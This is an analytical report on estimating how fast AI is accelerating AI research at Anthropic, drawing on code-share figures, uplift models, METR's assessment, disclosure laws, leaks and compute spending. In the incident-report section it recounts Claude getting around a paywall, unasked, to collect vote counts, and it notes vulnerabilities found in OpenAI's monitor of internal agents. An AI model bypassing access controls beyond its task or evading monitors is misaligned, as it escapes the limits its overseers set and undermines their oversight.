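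Anthropic's two latest figures are also hard to reconcile. If output per engineer was 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of it, the other 10% was 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. It's very unlikely that engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work also write 4.5 times as much by hand as they used to. Anthropic said of its earlier 80% figure that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files ordinary software generates automatically, which probably explains the discrepancy here too. If each engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be 44/45, or 98%. Forecasters can therefore learn little from whether the next announcement puts the share at 92% or 97%.

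### The share of research that Claude leads

The 26% figure is the most ambitious of the set because it covers research as well as programming. Anthropic published it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

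To see what this could mean for speed, suppose that the shares measure how researchers spent their time before AI, and that the 26% now takes them no time at all. If nothing else changed, they would be 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time needed for the 64% of work on which it collaborates, they would be

1/(0.64 ÷ 2 + 0.10) = 2.4 times as fast.

Most of the uplift in this example comes from work that Claude doesn't lead, so the 26% is of little use unless we know how much collaboration helps. The remaining 10% also becomes more of a bottleneck as everything else gets faster. Anthropic has already noticed this with code review, which people can't do as fast as Claude writes code.

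The share of tasks rated "led by Claude" rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the change may have been less abrupt than it looks. As with a benchmark score that starts near zero, a modest improvement could have moved many tasks just past the threshold for that category. Claude also assigned the ratings itself. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these, which would help.

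An earlier test at Anthropic shows how much results depend on which work a developer samples. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Anthropic reports in a footnote that on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

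### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for researcher uplift. The simplest version of the model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Uplift is then

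8^0.5 = √8 = 2.83.

This result depends heavily on β. The same formula would give 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", cuts the real growth in code to 8/1.83 = 4.4 times and the uplift to √4.4 = 2.1.

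### Why substitution hardly matters at eight times

The simple formula implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, σ, is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. The two might be complements, in which case σ is low and more code is of little use without more ideas to test. But if a researcher can run a hundred experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, they might be substitutes, and σ would be high.

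Kwa's general model adds g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then for any σ other than 1

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1),

where U is researcher uplift. Outsiders know that M is 8 but don't know g. For each σ, they can find the g that would produce eight times the code, and from that the uplift.

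| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers who can code much faster spend less time coding and more on whatever now holds them back. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. The first case is a large speed-up of less valuable work and the second is a small speed-up of more valuable work, but they give almost the same uplift.

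They match so closely only because M happens to be about 8. For σ near 1, the percentage change in uplift as σ rises is proportional to

−ln M + (ln M)²/2,

which is zero when ln M = 2, or M = 7.4. At 8 it is 0.08, so uplift barely moves.

Anthropic could narrow the range further by publishing how its researchers divide their time, since the possible shares in the table run from 17% to 83%.

### Objections to the estimate

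Kwa considers that much of the new code may be barely useful. Staff at METR, for example, now generate web interfaces and diagrams that they would never have written by hand. A second version of Kwa's model therefore separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code, which AI speeds up much less. In this version, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy.

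The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances research. They may spend too much of it directing AI agents if that is more fun than thinking about a difficult result. Some of the code may also be for products Anthropic sells, in which case the amount of code could grow eightfold without advancing research much.

Nate Rush of METR, a co-author of the 2025 trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, he argued, real code output has grown only about 2.5 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of √2.5 ≈ 1.6, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for Mythos Preview. Rush was also less sure than Kwa about whom Anthropic counts as an engineer. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have contributed code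 in the past twelve months, so the average could rise simply because people who rarely wrote code stopped contributing.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth. Code per person reached 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Unless Claude's code became much wordier in those six months, the later growth must have another cause. This is a good argument against blaming wordiness, but it doesn't rule out a large increase in code that nobody needed.

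The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. After all these adjustments, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but a range of 1.6 to 3.2 better reflects what the eightfold figure can support. The whole range is below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

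### From uplift to faster progress

Researchers need computing power to run experiments. Greenblatt suggests that research progress grows roughly as

(researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, and the uplift of 2.1, which is adjusted for wordiness, makes it 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on researcher speed were 0.3 instead of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.4 times as fast, and if it were 0.7, 2.1 times as fast.

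These figures treat all progress as the result of research, but models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. AI research acceleration is then (2/3) × 1.77 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5. Kwa leaves out this adjustment, so his 1.77 is best treated as the higher of two estimates based on the same uplift.

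Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of AI progress is an important threshold, but estimates of the researcher uplift needed to reach it differ widely. Kwa calculates 3.5, Greenblatt calculates 5.3, and Greenblatt puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around 8. Anthropic wrote in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If the observed uplift was 4, the company was implying a threshold of 40, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic has a very different model of AI progress or it never believed that its staff were four times as productive in the sense that matters here. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its reasoning because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

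The distinction between uplift and acceleration also explains how Anthropic could report in the same document a fourfold gain among its staff and an overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling. In its August risk report, Anthropic still didn't believe that AI had doubled the pace of research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, according to *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). By early November, Anthropic expected to reach its threshold for dramatically faster progress soon, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

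### Why 45 can't simply replace 8

Updating Kwa's estimate with the third-quarter figure, 45 times the code, does not give a reliable result. The simple formula gives an uplift of √45 = 6.7, but the general model gives 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 12.2 if it is 2. The highest answer is more than three times the lowest. At eight times the code, the answers happened to differ by only about 6%, which made the earlier result reliable.

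Kwa ruled out very low values of σ because they implied that researchers spent only 3.5% of their time coding. With 45 times as much code, even a σ of 0.5 implies about 4%, along with a 550-fold speed-up per hour of coding. The same test would now rule out all but the higher estimates of uplift. But before accepting that Anthropic's researchers have become seven or twelve times as productive, a forecaster should doubt the assumption that the extra code is as valuable as the old code.

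The jump itself is a reason for doubt, because code per person grew 1.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 and then more than fivefold between the second and third. New models and larger teams of agents may explain some of that. The two figures may also measure different things, since Anthropic described one as lines merged and the other as code contributed. The correction for wordiness is based on ten developers who used early-2025 tools on projects with strict standards for accepting code. Kwa warned that code could become more bloated if coding became so fast that researchers no longer had time to read it, and a 45-fold increase makes that much more likely.

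A better approach is to use an independent estimate of acceleration to work out how useful the new code could be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. If AI caused all of that increase, researcher uplift was about 3.5 by Kwa's calculation or 5.3 by Greenblatt's. With β at one half, useful code output must then have grown by the square of the uplift, or 12 or 28 times. Anthropic's engineers would have needed between 1.6 and 3.6 lines of code in the third quarter to achieve what one line did in 2024, and more if AI caused only part of the increase.

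## Using outside assessments, legal disclosures and leaks

METR's estimate is the best outside check on Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders can verify only part of it. METR published the assessment on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the work began on August 12 and ended on October 29, took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

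This access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. That risk might soften METR's criticism, but it doesn't suggest that METR's numbers are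 too high or too low.

### Dating models that the public never saw

To measure a trend, METR needed a date for every model, including those Anthropic never released. It dated the unreleased models by the day they became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

Release dates alone can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's staff get two models four months apart, and the second scores ten points higher on the ECI, a pace of 30 points a year. If the company releases the first model one month after staff get it and the second three months after, customers get them six months apart, and the pace looks like 20 points a year.

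According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Adding the newer internal models makes that harder to believe and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a mixture also fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The difference matters for forecasting because a one-time jump won't recur next year.

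The graph also shows that an unreleased model needn't be far ahead of public ones. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to three weeks of progress. Each pair may be different versions of the same underlying model. One of the two unreleased models, Model 2, is presumably the internal model that Anthropic had said in August it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

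### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

In its main analysis, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

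The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's figures understated how good its earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The table shows how this range affects the private lead by applying each figure to the ordinary pace of 15 points a year and to the estimated lead of about five months.

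| Acceleration | Where it comes from | Points per year | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 16.5 | 7 points |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 21 | 9 points |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 28.5 | 12 points |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 43.5 | 18 points |

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They warned that the benchmarks were increasingly too easy for the newest models, and that gains on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

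METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI research acceleration is the ratio of these speeds, 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7. With METR's figure of 1.4 in place of 2, it is 1.4/1.08 ≈ 1.3. Headlines that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast refer to the total speedup, including the part that AI didn't cause.

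### Why twelve times faster doesn't mean twelve times the progress

Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much AI helped them. According to Brinsa, the average answer in October was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up a person's own work about twelvefold, which METR considered very loose evidence. More concretely, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and it may find nothing useful.

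Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, tried to connect the two figures in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to produce a given increase in overall progress. If larger training runs provide a third of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, and AI doesn't speed up that third, then doubling the total requires better methods to provide 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 instead of 2/3. Researchers would therefore have to find better methods 2.5 times as fast.

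If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally in that search, and computing power is fixed, researchers must become 2.5² = 6.25 times as productive. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to keep up the new pace.

Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold poll result, but the calculation is so sensitive to the starting figure that many poll results would have seemed to fit. The table shows the same calculation without the adjustment for used-up ideas.

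| Overall acceleration caused by AI | Speed-up in finding better methods | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

The poll also asked about speed, and people tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. If the ratio of value to speed that METR (2026) found in its survey of technical workers applies here, work done 12 times faster would be worth 5.6 to 8 times as much. That uplift is plausible, but the estimate relies on an emoji vote and on a ratio measured among different people.

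### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

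The public can still examine the index scores, as dprkay did, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters to forecasters, but they can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with estimates of how fast its methods were improving. Forecasters should therefore treat the 1.9 as a measurement with known weaknesses and the 80% as the opinion of well-informed people.

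News reports can fail to distinguish missing evidence from redacted evidence. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had cited no decisive evidence that AI drove the gain. That is a fair description of the public version, but some evidence was redacted, and readers might wrongly conclude that METR had little. The full version might not be decisive either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

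Heavy redaction is not a reliable sign of dramatic progress. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting far more, but the subject had changed to speeding up AI research. Details of how to do that are valuable to a competitor whether the speed-up is large or small.

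A document without redactions can also leave out a lot. Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

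### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered the period up to July 15. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

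Using the private figures, METR worked out an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators that Anthropic tracks. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. If the estimate was 1.97 and its uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat. Most readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed a much lower probability.

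When a company says it is below a threshold, a forecaster should ask for the central estimate and the range. If neither is available, the statement rules out values far above the threshold but gives little information about values close to it. In this case, outsiders learned about the 1.97 just over 16 weeks after the July date the report applied to. At 28.5 points a year, Anthropic's models would have improved by about 9 points in that time.

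### What the law makes visible

Anthropic invited METR in. Laws can require disclosure from companies that would rather not invite outside assessors, but most of the information these laws require about internal models goes to officials, not the public.

| Rules | In force | Public documents | Confidential filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework | Quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days |
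| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The safety framework, detailed reports on models placed on the market, and serious incident reports |

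In California, the quarterly summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A safety framework describes how a developer intends to assess and manage severe risks. A forecaster can use it to learn which thresholds the company watches, but the framework needn't list the models that staff are using.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check claims that regulators in California and New York have to take on trust, but a forecaster working in December 2026 can't use these audits yet.

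Stock market filings are public as soon as a company files them, and the company can be liable for misleading investors. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it had to tell investors about its main risks. In early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, to meet the threshold the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

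Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Someone who saw only the announcement might have thought Anthropic had measured a doubling caused by AI. The legal risk of misleading investors is a good reason to believe the statement, but a forecaster still has to read how the threshold is defined.

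### Gaps in the rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the California, New York and EU rules with a federal bill introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight.

**Unclear scope.** The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use but don't define important terms such as "extensively". The EU AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company could argue that this exemption covers a model that helps build its successor. The federal bill could be enforced only after a developer released a system externally.

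A developer can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new tools without announcing a new version. The EU requires developers to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. California and New York require summaries every quarter, but if a company gives its staff a new model every ten weeks, one model could be introduced and replaced between two reports.

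Regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. New York's registration requirement identifies the developers but not their models. The federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first need to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and have access to live monitoring data.

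Their analysis describes the rules as of January 2026. The EU rules have since become easier to enforce, because in August the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. That power is less useful if the Commission doesn't know a model exists.

### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information to disclose about models that do important work inside a developer, including models that customers can also use.

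- On capabilities, developers would say how each model is related to the public ones, how it scores on a few benchmarks of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's internal AI computing it uses.
- On usage, they would list the kinds of task, how long models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- On safety, they would describe the safeguards and how they tested them.
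- On governance, they would say which uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access, and how they respond to worrying behaviour.

The capability items would help most in estimating a private lead. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. At the ordinary pace, ECI scores rise about 4 points in 90 days, so even a slightly old score would narrow the range in the earlier table. Their list doesn't include the date when most staff could first use each model. Adding it would let outsiders build a timeline like METR's without seeing trade secrets about training.

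These disclosures could also do harm. News that a company was moving computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. This would probably protect most secrets, but the public would again have to trust whoever saw the full version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena METR's full report.

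### Weighing leaks and anonymous sources

Leaks can reveal what companies have no duty to publish. Several leaks are much stronger evidence than one only if the sources know different things. Suppose an employee is 1.5 times as likely to call an internal model "far more powerful" if its lead is large as if it is small. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds of a large lead by 1.5^10, or about 58. If all ten employees were reacting to the same demonstration at a staff meeting, their reports would multiply the odds by little more than 1.5.

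How sources learned what they know affects how much weight their accounts deserve. An account from someone who ran the tests is better evidence than accounts from several people who heard about them. Sources at two companies are also more informative than the same number at one, because they are unlikely to have seen the same model. The two dozen people behind the Axios report came from both camps of a debate at two companies, so their accounts are stronger evidence than ten accounts that trace back to one rumour.

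People with opposite motives can favor the same claim, so their biases don't always cancel out. An employee who owns shares benefits if the public thinks the company's models are extraordinary, and one who wants the government to slow AI development also has a reason to describe them that way, though both may be honest. A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the interests or expectations of the person making it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

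A leak is much more useful if it contains a measurement. A claim that a model is "far more powerful" could describe a lead of almost any size. A claim that it scored "six points higher on Anthropic's index in October" could still be false, but a forecaster can convert the six points to months, compare the result with other estimates and check the score if the company later publishes it. The measurement also has to be of the right thing. A claim that people work "twelve times faster" is precise, but it is their own estimate of their speed.

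A forecaster can combine these rules by comparing the leak with what people would probably say if unreleased models were only slightly ahead of public ones. Excited staff, a few impressive results and worries about safety would be common whether the lead was small or large. A dated test score that no public model can match would be rare if the lead were small, so it should change the estimate much more.

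The law also affects which employees report dangers. Kwon and Casper note that California protects some who do, while New York's act has no such protection. These reports go to officials or to people inside the company, so the public may not see them. Public silence from a company's staff is therefore weak evidence that there's nothing to report.

### What incident reports reveal

An incident report usually gives a date and a specific action, so it can serve as an unplanned demonstration. Bot Mutiny summarises a case in which Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts in the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. Anthropic confirmed that nobody had asked Claude to do this and that Claude had not accessed individual voters' records. The incident shows that Anthropic was using Claude for internal work with access to outside websites and that the model could take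 such a step without being asked, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Companies also have less reason to exaggerate an incident than a success. Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months was embarrassing, so it is fairly credible. It also gives some idea of the amount of internal activity, with 133 million chats over that period, or about 400,000 a day. Few marketing announcements include a number as useful, though this one covers contractors and doesn't show how much Anthropic's researchers used its best models.

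The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of AI's risks or abilities. It rises if companies use AI more, monitor it more closely or face stricter reporting rules, even if the models stay the same. It can also be low because nobody noticed the incidents. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version used up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected deployed systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

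## Inferring hidden use from computing power, money and hiring

A developer can hide a model much more easily than the chips, electricity and money needed to run it. Manufacturers report their sales, anyone can photograph a data center from above, and publicly traded companies have to publish accounts. Outsiders can use this information to estimate how much computing power a developer has and sometimes how much of it serves customers. The developer can use the rest for work that outsiders don't see.

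### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip sales set an upper limit on AI use, including hidden use, because nobody can use more computing power than manufacturers have shipped. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Counting chips would understate this growth because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

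Sales figures don't show who uses the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts what they use instead of what they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, so chip totals can't rule out a large secret project elsewhere. Estimates are especially rough for companies with many businesses. The range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

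Analysts can use satellite images of new buildings and their cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site could draw. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon supplies computing power to Anthropic. An image of the site can reveal an expansion months before anyone announces it. But the building looks the same from above whether the chips inside are training a model, serving customers or idle for lack of software.

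Electricity use has the same limitation, and it also understates growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported in September 2025 that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, while the computing power used in training grew about fourfold a year. More efficient chips, less precise arithmetic and longer training runs accounted for the difference.

A supplier's financial disclosures can also reveal a customer's plans. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares in May 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 38% of Anthropic's total spending on computing in the third quarter.

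### How developers divide their computing power

Developers use computing power to serve customers, carry out the final training runs for released models, run experiments, and provide AI to their own staff. Published figures usually split this into only two categories, serving customers and everything else.

| Developer and period | Total computing cost | Research and training | Serving customers |
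|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $7 billion | About $5 billion (71%) | About $2 billion (29%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Most of it | Less than a third |

The OpenAI row is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports of the company's late-year projections, and they fit what Anthropic later told investors. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's computing expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.4 billion. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's 2025 figure leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible given the $3.4 billion Anthropic spent in the first quarter of 2026.

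The last row comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares in the United States. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported the split. The customer share is an estimate.

There is no equally recent split for OpenAI. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power, but the payments don't show whether customers or OpenAI's own staff used the chips.

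Epoch AI found that final training runs take a small part of the research budget at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It had earlier estimated OpenAI's 2024 share at roughly a tenth. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas at scale to learn which ones work, while a company further behind can learn from the leaders and skip many of those experiments.

### An upper limit on internal use

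Subtracting what goes to customers and final training runs from the total gives an upper limit on internal use, though none of these figures measures internal use alone. Anthropic in the first half of 2026 is the best case to try this on, because its total is known.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure is reliable, but estimates of the capacity it bought are not. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the rent for an H100 at around $2 an hour in spring 2026. At that price, Anthropic could have rented 1.0 million H100s for six months.

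A calculation from building costs gives almost twice as many. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the supplier recovers the building cost over five years, a gigawatt costs

38 ÷ 5 + 0.9 = $8.5 billion a year.

Anthropic was spending at a rate of $17.9 billion a year, enough for 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew on about 1.9 gigawatts, so at the same ratio Anthropic would have 1.9 million. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the suppliers make no profit. The first estimate, which assumes market rental prices, is probably too low, because a company renting on this scale should pay less.

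The figure for **customers' share**, "less than a third", is a maximum, but calculating an upper limit on internal use requires a minimum for that share. The table below uses 30% as a central guess and 25% as a low one.

Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing. This is the best available guide to Anthropic's share, though it is two years old and from a different company. Even the training estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the range here is 3% to 30%. Its "likely" estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, enough for final training runs to use up Anthropic's whole research budget.

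| Billions of dollars, rounded separately | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Less customers | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Less final training runs | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Left for experiments and internal use | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The upper limit is therefore about $6.5 billion, or 73% of Anthropic's computing budget. It comes from the high column because subtracting too much would make the limit too low, although the central column is a better guess at what was left.

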